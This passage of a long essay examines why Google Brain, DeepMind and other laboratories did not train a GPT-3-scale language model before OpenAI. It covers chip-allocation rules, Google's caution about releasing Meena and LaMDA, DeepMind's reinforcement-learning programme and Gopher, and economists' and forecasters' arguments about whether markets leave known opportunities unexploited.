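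Those six would probably train a model less than a third of the planned size, and other groups in the laboratory would do the same with their own ideas. The laboratory would end up with several medium-sized models, which is roughly what the table of Google's models shows. A manager who shared the majority's 30% estimate and could assign 200 chips would have built the large model, so changing who decides would have been enough, without changing anyone's beliefs.

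Managers also got no warning from the market that anything was wrong, because its prices reflected demand only for jobs that researchers could afford. Shazeer told Patel that Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, used to call opportunity cost the company's biggest cost, ahead of taxes, although Shazeer wasn't certain he had the quotation right. If that was Google's view, its chip market was badly designed to measure opportunity cost.

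Luan connected the market to an older style of research. From about 2012 to 2017, he said, a researcher and three close friends could write a paper that changed the field. An equal division of chips suits such work, since nobody knows in advance which small idea will succeed, and Google developed the transformer this way. Luan believed the field changed in 2017 and most laboratories didn't notice. He thought a research leader should move people and chips to the few ideas that were working and close down the rest, and he said Google had no practice at this.

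Google's leaders may have kept the market because they still preferred many small projects to one large one. In that case the small budgets resulted from a decision, not inertia. Nobody has published a document in which a manager at Brain compares the two policies. From what Luan says, it seems more likely that the rule simply stayed in place after the best use of the chips had changed.

### How far other insiders support Luan

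Luan has an interest in telling the story this way. He helped run OpenAI, which built GPT-3 first, and he credits its success to focus and "big swings", the approach he says he promoted there. When he gave the interview, he was running Adept, a start-up that competed with Google for researchers and customers. He worked at Brain only after GPT-3, so he can describe firsthand how the market worked in his own year there, but not what happened in 2018 or 2019. The timing does support his account in one respect, because Google's researchers knew the GPT-3 results by then. If he still found it hard to gather enough chips for one large model, a lack of evidence was not the reason.

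Meena is harder to fit into his account. Business Insider (2023) quotes Shazeer as saying that the engineer Daniel De Freitas got few staff for the chatbot and began it as a "20% project", Google's term for work done in a fifth of an employee's time. De Freitas then recruited what Shazeer called an army of helpers who were neglecting their real jobs. This is the kind of persuasion Luan described, and it got a side project a month on 1,024 chips, more than a third of the compute for GPT-3. So the rules did not prevent very large runs, at least for somebody with a popular idea and a lot of energy, but they probably made such runs rarer and left the choice of project to whoever was best at recruiting.

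When Latent Space asked Dean in early 2026 whether Luan was right about the market for chips, he said he would "somewhat agree". He added that he had written a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid" to fragment Google's resources. Brain had a language-model project, other parts of Google's research division had models that combined text and images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. Google had divided its best people and ideas as well as its chips. Dean proposed a single project, which became Gemini, Google's current family of models.

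Dean's evidence is valuable because he was criticising an organisation he had helped to lead and still worked for. *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reported that he left to found a company that August. But his memo mentions DeepMind projects from 2022, two years after GPT-3, and it was about rivalry between departments, whereas Luan described credits held by individuals. Together, the two accounts show that Google had trouble concentrating its compute over several years. Neither account shows that anyone at Brain proposed a model like GPT-3 in 2019 and failed to get the chips for it, which would be the best evidence for inertia.

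### Meena, LaMDA and the decision not to release them

Google's executives did, however, make decisions about its chatbots. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, describes one. After Google presented its chatbot Meena in a research paper in January 2020, the team wanted to let outsiders use it, perhaps in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project, the leadership refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

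Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and compute. He and De Freitas asked Google to open it to outside researchers, offer a public demonstration, and build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public version. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. A year later, Google considered releasing LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later dismissed, said the company dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal arguments.

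Shazeer said, according to Business Insider, that Google did not think a chatbot would become popular enough to justify the risk to its reputation. This counts as rational doubt, because Google weighed a risk against a benefit. The risk was real. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into praising Hitler, and some Google employees worried about a repeat. In early 2023, Google's and Microsoft's demonstrations of chatbots for searching the web both contained factual errors, and Microsoft had to limit its product after users reported disturbing conversations. Google told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

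The executives' estimate of demand turned out to be far too low, but OpenAI's own staff made the same mistake about ChatGPT.

None of this explains why Google had no GPT-3 in May 2020. The Meena team asked for a release after it had trained the model, and a ban on release does not stop anyone from training another. By January 2022 Google had described a LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, which it trained on 1,024 chips in 58 days, with slightly more compute than GPT-3. Google had used the same number and generation of chips for Meena in 2019, so it could have trained a model of GPT-3's size then by running them for about twice as long as it did for Meena.

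Caution about releases could still have discouraged training indirectly, since a model that Google would never release had to justify its cost through internal uses like better search results. This caution also led De Freitas and Shazeer to leave in late 2021 and found Character, a company that offers chatbots, although Pichai had personally asked them to stay. In 2024 Google got Shazeer back through a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, including a licence for his company's technology (IBTimes, *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*). That was about 180 times what Andy Jones thought GPT-3 had cost, though Google paid it when the value of chatbots was already widely known.

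### Whether Google was protecting its search income

Current and former employees told the Journal, in the report that Fox Business carried, that executives were also wary of what a public chatbot might do to search advertising. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A program that answers questions directly may give users less reason to click on ads, and it could anger news publishers, who depend on visitors from Google.

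The threat to advertising is an example of the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year from an old product and could earn $12 billion from a new one that replaces it. The firm gains only $2 billion by switching, while a newcomer would gain the whole $12 billion and so has much more reason to develop the new product.

The argument depends on nobody else launching the new product. If a competitor does, the incumbent loses some of its old income anyway, without the new product to make up for it. The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars a year, for a search company that earns $100 billion. They assume that releasing a chatbot reduces the company's advertising income, and that a rival's chatbot reduces the company's income most when it has no chatbot of its own ready.

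| Plan | No rival launches | A rival launches | Average if the chance of a rival is 20% | Average if it is 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train no chatbot | 100 | 70 | 94 | 82 |
| Train one and hold it back | 100 | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| Release one early | 95 | 85 | 93 | 89 |

The table leaves out the cost of training because it is too small to show. On these figures, the company should hold its chatbot back as long as it thinks a rival is less than 50% likely to launch one. That resembles what Google did with LaMDA. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built partly on LaMDA's technology, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It presumably could not have done this so quickly without a model in reserve.

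The same figures do not justify failing to train a model at all. Having one ready saves $10 billion if a rival appears, so spending $15 million on it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a rival is above 0.15%. A company that wanted to protect its search income should have been among the first to train a very large language model, even if it planned to keep the model private. So the replacement effect could explain why Google was slow to release chatbots, but it makes Google's failure to build GPT-3 first more puzzling.

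The effect was also weak for most of Google's intended uses of language models in 2019. BERT improved search results without threatening Google's income. Only a product that answered questions in place of search results would have threatened it, and before ChatGPT few people thought such a product was close.

### What happened to the leading makers of chip-printing machines

The economist Rebecca Henderson tried to separate the effects of poor incentives from those of poor organisation on leading makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. New kinds of aligner appeared every few years, and the leading firm in one generation usually lost its lead in the next.

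In 1993 Henderson reported evidence for both explanations. Established firms spent more than newcomers on improving existing kinds of machine, as one would expect from firms with profits to protect. When they tried to develop a radically new machine, their research was much less productive than that of newcomers. A lack of incentive can explain why a firm spends less, but it doesn't easily explain why the firm gets less for each dollar. Henderson attributed the lower productivity to habits and ways of working that suited the old machines.

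In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described how the aligner maker Kasper lost ground to Canon. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's machine and reported that it was merely a copy of their own. The parts were similar, but Canon had changed how they worked together, which made its machine much more accurate. Kasper's engineers missed the change because they knew the parts so well.

GPT-3 used a Google design and contained almost nothing that a Brain researcher would have found new in 2020. Luan recalled that the model section he and a colleague wrote for the GPT-2 paper was so short and ordinary that they expected established researchers to hate its lack of novelty. OpenAI changed how people used a model, replacing a separately trained system for each task with one network and a prompt. A researcher who judged GPT-3 by its parts could easily have thought there was nothing to copy.

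Google differed from the established aligner makers Henderson studied. Their research on new machines was poor, while Brain was producing some of the best AI research in the world, including much of what OpenAI used. Google struggled to choose one result and give it enough chips, but it overcame this problem much faster than the aligner makers overcame theirs.

### Sergey Brin's admission

In December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a public conversation that Google had "for sure messed up" (Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). He said it had "underinvested", had not taken the transformer as seriously as it should have when it published the design eight years earlier, and had not necessarily spent enough on scaling up compute. He also said the company was "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI went ahead, which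 he called a very smart insight.

Brin saw the earlier part of this history first-hand. He was president of Alphabet until December 2019, so he could have found money for a much larger model when the transformer was new. He left that post a month before Google presented Meena, which makes him a weaker source on why executives kept the chatbots private in 2020 and 2021. He stayed on the board, though, and IBTimes reported that in 2024 he was already calling Google too timid about releasing AI applications.

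Brin was also speaking after ChatGPT, when it was clear that a larger investment in 2018 would have paid off. He did not say what evidence available in 2018 should have persuaded him. By late 2025 the admission did Google little harm, since it had caught up with its competitors and was spending enormous sums on AI. A company in that position may even benefit from saying that it had spent too little.

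Brin's words support two of the explanations. Not taking a discovery seriously points to inertia or disbelief rather than a calculation that the returns would be too low. Being scared of what a chatbot might say implies that somebody did think about the risks, and perhaps exaggerated them. Brin's account of supervising Dean's early work on neural networks also suggests little direction from the top. He recalled telling Dean to do whatever he wanted, and being mildly pleased to hear that the networks could tell cats from dogs. He presented this as trust in technical people. It served Google well while good ideas cost little to try, but it left nobody responsible for deciding that one of them deserved half the chips.

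Brin says Google should have spent more on compute, but he did not say that OpenAI had been right about scaling in general. Later in the same event, a student asked what would come after scaling, and he replied that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute over the past decade. He called compute the dessert that comes after the main course and the vegetables. Brain's researchers had much the same priorities in 2019, when they were looking for cheaper ways to make models large.

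## What DeepMind was funding instead of large language models

DeepMind, Alphabet's other AI laboratory, could devote many chips to one project more easily than Google Brain could, as its Go program AlphaGo Zero had shown. DeepMind published no very large language model before December 2021. For most of that time, this was because its leaders had a different theory of how to build intelligence and spent their money on work based on that theory.

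### Parts of a brain, trained by reward

The theory relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The program doesn't need to be given the right answers, but it does need an environment to act in. DeepMind mostly used games, which have built-in scores and can be run thousands at a time on a computer.

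In 2017 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and three colleagues wrote in the journal *Neuron* that studying the brain could suggest new algorithms and help a laboratory decide which algorithms to keep funding. If a method works badly in a computer but the brain seems to depend on something like it, they argued, more engineering is probably worthwhile. One of their examples was DeepMind's Atari program, which stored moments of past play and trained on them again, much as the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays recent experience.

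This rule for allocating a research budget gives little reason to fund a model like GPT-3, because no animal learns about the world by predicting billions of words of text.

DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020), published two months before the GPT-3 paper, presented the first program to beat a human tester's score on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. The program combined several parts, including a reward for reaching situations it had not yet seen in the current game, a measure of what was new across its whole training, and a controller that chose how much to explore and how far ahead to look. Gwern Branwen had this sort of program in mind when he described DeepMind as building intelligence piece by piece.

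But some of DeepMind's researchers did not think they had to design the pieces. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce perception, memory, language and the other abilities of an intelligent agent. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. The proposal resembles the scaling hypothesis in that a simple objective produces complex abilities, but here the agent learns by acting. Silver and his colleagues acknowledged the success of models that predict text, but doubted that prediction alone would produce the full range of language abilities, because people speak to get something done.

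### Compute for games

DeepMind spent heavily on methods it trusted. Its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate records of human games and then trained for 44 days against a league of versions of itself, including some whose only role was to find the others' weaknesses.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a later DeepMind paper, lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames of play, which is about 47 years of continuous play per game at the Atari's 60 frames a second. Agent57's score on the game Alien rose from about 3,100 after one billion frames to about 253,000 after 90 billion. Frames are not a measure of compute, and Agent57's networks were small, but DeepMind clearly accepted that some results need an enormous amount of training.

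The same tables also give some support to DeepMind's preference for better ideas. The newer program scored about 218,000 at Asteroids after 200 million frames, twice what Agent57 scored with 450 times as much play. But at Alien it reached only a third of Agent57's score after a billion frames. A laboratory with this experience would expect more training to help, but would also expect a cleverer method to make most of it unnecessary.

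AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports the same conclusion. It won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020, and the version DeepMind later published took the equivalent of 64 chips about 11 days to train. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

### Gopher, trained in 2020 and published in 2021

While AlphaFold was winning its contest, DeepMind was already training Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which made it larger than GPT-3 (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). The training ran for 920 hours in November and December 2020 on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips, four times as many as Google had used for its chatbot Meena.

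Gopher's final training run took at least 6.3 × 10^23 operations, including recomputing some intermediate results to save memory. Without that recomputation, it needed about 1.6 times the compute of GPT-3. At Andy Jones's figure of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, the final run would have cost about $7.3 million.

A 920-hour run that finished by the end of December must have started by about 22 November, less than six months after the GPT-3 paper. In that time DeepMind also had to collect training text, and it gathered the web pages in November itself. Microsoft had needed about as long just to reproduce the far smaller BERT-Large, so DeepMind's pace doesn't look like inertia. DeepMind did already have some experience with language models. Jack Rae and others there had published one in 2019, but its new feature was a compressed memory for earlier text, which fits the programme of building parts.

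Outsiders couldn't see any of this. When Branwen found no other model near GPT-3's size in late October 2020, DeepMind was less than four weeks from starting to train one, Gopher. When Jones looked back on his forecast the following spring, Gopher had been finished for months, but DeepMind didn't publish it until December 2021, a year after training it. Jones had been closer to right about the speed of the reaction than he knew, though he had greatly overestimated its size.

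Rae and colleagues justified the project by arguing that language is central to intelligence because it lets people share ideas efficiently, and that predicting text is a simple objective with plentiful training data. They also cited scaling laws, which had predicted gains from size, and GPT-3, which had achieved them. They called the development of safe AI "a central motivation" because people will need to explain subtle wishes to advanced systems and understand the systems' explanations in return. Geoffrey Irving, the last author listed, had come from OpenAI, where he had proposed using debates between AI systems to help humans supervise them.

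The paper does not mention customers. The model's documentation lists research as its main use and DeepMind's own researchers as its intended users, and it rules out a public release. A company would not normally admit in a scientific paper to chasing a competitor, and this one was written a year after the decision. Still, DeepMind sold nothing to the public, so OpenAI's early sales can hardly have mattered to it. GPT-3 changed DeepMind's spending by showing what a large model could do. That change is better evidence for the disbelief explanation than anything in Google Brain's history, because Brain already had prominent believers in scale.

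The results gave DeepMind some reason to keep its old doubts. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where Rae and colleagues could compare them, with the largest gains in reading comprehension and fact-checking. Logical and mathematical reasoning improved much less with size. The team suspected that other designs would eventually replace plain transformers. A separate DeepMind project had built a 7-billion-parameter model that could look up passages in its training text. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training compute.

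### DeepMind's accounts

Money was not what held DeepMind back before Gopher. The company's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) and the reports that followed in 2022 and 2024 contain these figures, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Revenue | Administration expenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 265 | 717 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 |

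All of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research, so Alphabet could set whatever price it liked. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) cites a source who told CNBC that the 2020 jump in revenue, which turned a loss of £477 million into a profit of £44 million, might be "creative accounting". The profit is therefore weak evidence that the research had become more valuable, and DeepMind's expenses are a better guide to how much Alphabet was willing to spend.

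Alphabet was willing to spend a lot on DeepMind. According to Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), a Google subsidiary in Ireland waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, and DeepMind's parent agreed to keep funding it for at least another year. Jones's $15 million estimate for the whole GPT-3 project is about £11 million, or 1.5% of DeepMind's 2019 expenses.

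DeepMind spent most of its money on staff. TechTalks put staff costs in 2020 at £467 million for around 1,000 employees, or 60% of all expenses. Changing direction therefore mainly meant getting some highly paid researchers to work on something else, and many of them had joined because they liked the existing programme.

The same article warned that depending on Alphabet might push DeepMind towards research that made money quickly. More of this pressure might have helped language models, since Alphabet had more use for them than for a program that played StarCraft.

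### What Hassabis and Legg have said since

Hassabis believed that a system could not understand the world from text alone. He thought that someone who had read all of Wikipedia but never picked up a glass, for example, would not know what weight feels like. He called this the grounding problem and "the first thing I misjudged", according to *The Infinity Machine* (2026) by Sebastian Mallaby, who met him regularly for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. DeepMind's founding business plan had already listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses.

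He had also overestimated how varied human life is. He told Mallaby that a few years earlier he might have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take something like 10^50 bits of information. The internet's roughly 14 trillion words turned out to be enough to capture most of it. He said that a model trained on all those words could have turned out "pathetic", and that he would have expected that result.

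Both reasons concern what a model can learn from text, and neither is about profit. Hassabis did not doubt that compute mattered. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, says that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 mainly because Google credibly promised enough compute. But he thought text was the wrong thing to use it on.

His explanation of why he was wrong about grounding fits ChatGPT better than GPT-3. He now thinks that language models get some of their grounding from the people developers hire to rate their answers. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which preceded Gopher, without any such ratings. To its credit, DeepMind had therefore started testing the idea at full scale before its chief executive had the explanation he now gives.

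DeepMind also showed some snobbery. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer thinks that DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling laws around 2019. Gopher suggests that DeepMind fell months behind in training large models and much further behind in offering them to the public.

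Shane Legg, another co-founder, had forecast human-level AI for around 2028 since long before GPT-3, largely because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. In 2023 he repeated the forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said language models still lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn quickly from particular events. Legg could be as confident in the growth of compute as anyone at OpenAI and still think an intelligent system needed a component that language models did not have.

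### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Google combined DeepMind and Brain into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Around that time, he told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In its 2023 accounts, DeepMind said the teams came together "to accelerate progress" in AI and that this had no impact on the company's operations during the year.

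In February 2026, Hassabis gave a more practical reason for the merger. He said that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, and that having two groups was getting complicated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). This agrees with Jeff Dean's memo about fragmented resources, although both men had an interest in making the merger look sensible.

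In late 2020 DeepMind could train Gopher for something like 1% of its yearly expenses, so Alphabet could easily have paid for two or three such models alongside AlphaStar and AlphaFold. By the time of GPT-4, the hardware for a single leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Whether backing another method was a mistake

Reinforcement learning was a reasonable main programme for DeepMind because it had already produced results that nobody else could match, and in 2019 there was little evidence that predicting text would lead to general abilities. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming, where Gopher had gained least from size. Alphabet was probably better off with two laboratories that held different theories.

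Backing different theories spreads risk only if someone covers each important possibility, and nobody at Alphabet had covered very large language models. Brain split its chips among medium-sized language models while DeepMind worked on games and proteins. No published document shows that Alphabet's management planned this division or noticed the gap.

DeepMind could have funded large language models cheaply. Suppose its leaders had thought in 2019 that text prediction had only a 5% chance of becoming the main route to general AI. If they had given it 5% of that year's expenses, they would have spent about £36 million, more than three times Jones's estimate of GPT-3's cost. Spending much less would have made sense only if they were very sure that text was a dead end, and Hassabis's arguments about tumblers and Wikipedia don't seem strong enough to justify that confidence.

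The best defence of DeepMind's choice is that OpenAI tested large language models for it, and waiting for the results set DeepMind back only about half a year. It caught up technically quickly. In 2022 its researchers showed that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained with about the same compute on more than four times as much text, performed better. The defence is weaker for 2019, because DeepMind could not have known then that OpenAI would publish so much. OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 in 2023, and a laboratory that had waited for those results would have learned much less.

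## Can a market leave a large, known opportunity unexploited?

Google, DeepMind and Microsoft each had their own reasons for not training a model like GPT-3 in 2019, but an economist might doubt that those reasons mattered much. If a very large language model was obviously profitable, then when one company passed it up because of bad habits or a mistaken theory, another should have built it. Nobody was rushing to do so, and by this argument either the profit was not that large or people did not know about it.

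In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that forgets to set up a sales department. It keeps improving its products but sells almost none until the chief executive notices, and sales jump into the millions overnight. The company had an overhang, but only because its chief executive ignored an obvious way to make money for years. Alexander used this example to explain the views of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until early 2021. Christiano expects AI companies to care a lot about money and so to leave few such gaps.

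### What market efficiency means for shares

The argument borrows from the theory of financial markets. A market is efficient with respect to some body of information if nobody can use that information to earn more, on average, than the normal return for the risk they take. For a share that pays no dividend, this means

price today = expected price in a year, given the information ÷ (1 + normal return)

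If investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year and the normal return is 10%, the price should be $100. At $90 a buyer would expect to make about 22%, so people would buy until the price rose to $100. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three versions of the claim that prices reflect available information. The first covers only past prices, the second covers all public information, and the third also covers what insiders know.

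An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), which applies the efficient market hypothesis to AI, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that the current price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower.

Prices can also reflect information that very few people have. Chow and his co-authors give the example of Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen 461% after the American government announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954. Shares in the producers of other candidate metals had not moved. He correctly concluded that the bombs used lithium, a fact that was secret, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper.

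### Why the argument is weaker for new products

Anyone with money who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it within minutes, but training a model like GPT-3 took thousands of chips, a team that could keep them all working together, and several months. Perhaps ten organisations could have done it in 2020. If each had an independent 20% chance of seeing the opportunity and acting on it, there would have been an 11% chance that none of them did. With a hundred such organisations, the chance would have been about one in five billion. The real organisations read the same papers and hired from each other, so the chance that all ten would miss the opportunity was probably well above 11%.

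OpenAI built GPT-3 with Microsoft's backing, which partly supports the economist's view that a market won't leave a large, known opportunity unexploited. But one lab building a large model does nothing to correct the other labs until it starts to take their customers or staff, whereas one buyer with enough money can correct a share price for everyone.

Outsiders also had no good way to bet against the firms that neglected the opportunity. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can short it by borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later, hopefully at a lower price. Somebody who realised in 2020 that Google was neglecting language models could have shorted its parent company, Alphabet. They would have lost more than their whole stake by the end of 2024, because Alphabet's shares more than doubled. Search advertising mattered far more to the price than one missed research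 project. The public could not buy shares in OpenAI either, because it was a private company.

Even in share markets, prices can't reflect all information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that if they did, an investor who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would have no information to reflect. In their model, investors buy research until the extra trading profit just covers its cost, so some mispricing always remains.

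Jones estimated that finding out what a model of GPT-3's size could do cost around $15 million. A laboratory that expects someone else to publish the answer has little reason to pay that, so it isn't surprising that few did. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument makes it plausible that firms left gains of tens of millions of dollars unclaimed. It is a much weaker explanation for an unclaimed trillion dollars, because a gain that large would pay for the research thousands of times over.

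Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a book on this problem in 2017, *Inadequate Equilibria*. He distinguishes prices that nobody can predict from mistakes that nobody can profit from. For example, many people may be quite sure that houses in their city are overpriced, but they can't short a house, so the price may stay too high. He also lists situations in which large gains for society can go unclaimed: the decision-maker doesn't benefit from deciding well, the decision-maker can't tell which expert to believe, or several things would have to change at once.

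Each of Yudkowsky's reasons why a gain might go unclaimed had some counterpart in the large laboratories. An executive who approved a failed $100 million model would have taken the blame personally, while most of the gain from a successful one would have gone to shareholders. Noam Shazeer's confidence in language models was no use to a manager who couldn't tell it from any other researcher's enthusiasm. Researchers at Google Brain had to give up their chips together or not at all. But almost any organisation will match some of these reasons, and a match doesn't show that there was a gain to claim.

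### Known to whom?

By July 2020, different people knew different parts of the case for scaling, and the people who knew the most about it were the least able to act on it.

| Who | What they knew | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers at OpenAI and a few at Google | The loss fell predictably with size, and they expected much larger models to be far more capable | Ask for chips, or leave |
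| Executives at the large firms | GPT-3's published results and, at Microsoft, the value of language models to Google Search | Approve a large project |
| Outside investors | The same papers, if they read them | Buy shares in chipmakers |

In 2020, a small group knew that the technical trend was large, but even they didn't know how much customers would pay for a much larger model, so nobody knew that the profits would be large.

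Comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?* compare AI with electric cars. Carmakers, their executives and their investors all knew where the industry was going, but they moved slowly. Gwern Branwen's explanation was that "there was no fire alarm", meaning no public signal that would make everybody act at the same time. Another commenter thought GPT-3 had turned out to be the alarm for AI.

Investors had been warning carmakers. On 1 July 2020, four weeks before Jones's post, Tesla overtook Toyota as the world's most valuable carmaker, although it had sold about 367,500 cars in 2019 and Toyota had sold more than ten million. Established carmakers could see how highly investors valued a company that made only electric cars, but most still moved slowly.

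Carmakers had a good reason not to switch to electric cars for much of the 2010s. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, battery packs cost more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $137 in 2020. The price of a 60-kilowatt-hour pack for a medium-sized car therefore fell from about $66,000 to about $8,200. A carmaker that switched in 2010 would have lost money on nearly every car. Tesla didn't report a full year's profit until 2020, and two other electric-car start-ups, Fisker and Coda, went bankrupt in 2013. Ford invested heavily and lost $4.7 billion on electric vehicles in 2023 alone.

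A whole industry can know where a technology is heading and still be right to wait, because a technology that will eventually succeed may not be profitable yet. But the carmakers' reason for waiting only partly applies to Google. Switching to electric cars meant spending billions to build new factories and scrap old ones. Training a language model of GPT-3's size cost less than developing a single new car, and it didn't require Google to stop any of its existing work.

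### Christiano and Yudkowsky on where big jumps happen

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Much of their disagreement was about whether investors and firms reliably get to an important technology early.

Christiano held that markets do exploit known opportunities once enough money is at stake. In 2018 he argued that if it is worth raising some large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world. Whoever did so would have collected six months of enormous profits. On this view, progress looks gradual in anything that many people are trying hard to improve, because somebody takes each step as soon as it is profitable.

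AlphaGo looked like a counterexample. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster computers and inflated ratings, he estimated that DeepMind was roughly ten years ahead of the trend. He had first guessed five.

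He thought this was possible because few people had spent money on Go. Large jumps happen in neglected areas, where a serious team can overtake a few hobbyists and academics. They become rarer as an area turns into an industry, and he thought deep learning was quickly and predictably becoming one. In his view, even the atomic bomb, the usual example of a sudden jump, came from a country that was already outspending everyone else on weapons.

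Yudkowsky replied that if investors were that alert, financial markets would react much earlier than they do. Share prices were falling that month as Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, came close to defaulting, but he had been reading about its troubles for several weeks. Traders had also been slow to react to Covid and the American mortgage crisis. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter. If prices there move late and suddenly, he saw no reason to expect AI investment to be early and smooth.

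Evergrande was a poor example, because Christiano pointed out that the American market had fallen by about 1.5% in the latest few days after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise. Covid suits Yudkowsky's argument better. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record high on 19 February 2020, weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, and then fell 34% by 23 March. But it was back at a record by August, so it isn't obvious that the February price was wrong rather than the March one.

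He also rejected the inference that half the money would bring roughly half the benefit, because some inventions do almost nothing until the last piece is in place. He said that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions existed a year before Bitcoin.

On Christiano's view, language models were still a neglected area in 2020. OpenAI could spend a hundred times more on GPT-3 than on GPT-2 because spending had started so low, just as DeepMind could greatly increase its spending on Go. His view easily allows for an overlooked $15 million project, but it makes an overlooked $1 billion project with a trillion-dollar prize unlikely, because somebody should already have been making good money from a $100 million version, and nobody was.

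Nobody had built such a model, but on Yudkowsky's view that is only weak evidence that building one wouldn't pay. He described how boards may wait for an exciting result and then commit $100 million at once. His view gives Jones only limited support, though, because he didn't think a larger GPT-3 was the missing opportunity. He expected the decisive step to need new ideas as well as more compute.

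More than a year after GPT-3's release, Yudkowsky and Christiano both saw little commercial value in it, though Jones had called that value obvious and immediate. Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that is almost worthless because it handles only 99% of road situations, and Christiano called it "still really dumb". They disagreed about much else, and both took advanced AI more seriously than most executives did.

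### Cotra's adjustment for efficient markets

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She spread her probabilities over a very wide range of amounts, then adjusted them using what she called an "efficient markets" argument. If about as much compute as DeepMind used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already, or at least one with a massive economic impact. She therefore removed the probability she had given to the low amounts and scaled up the rest to total 100%.

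Ruling out the possibility that an affordable amount of compute is enough, because no company has succeeded with it, assumes that a company would certainly have tried. Suppose a forecaster initially gives this possibility a 20% chance. If there is a 90% chance that some company would have succeeded by now in that case, the lack of any success should lower the 20% to about 2%. If there is only a 30% chance, it should lower it to about 15%. The size of the adjustment therefore depends almost entirely on how alert firms are to such opportunities, which is what is in dispute.

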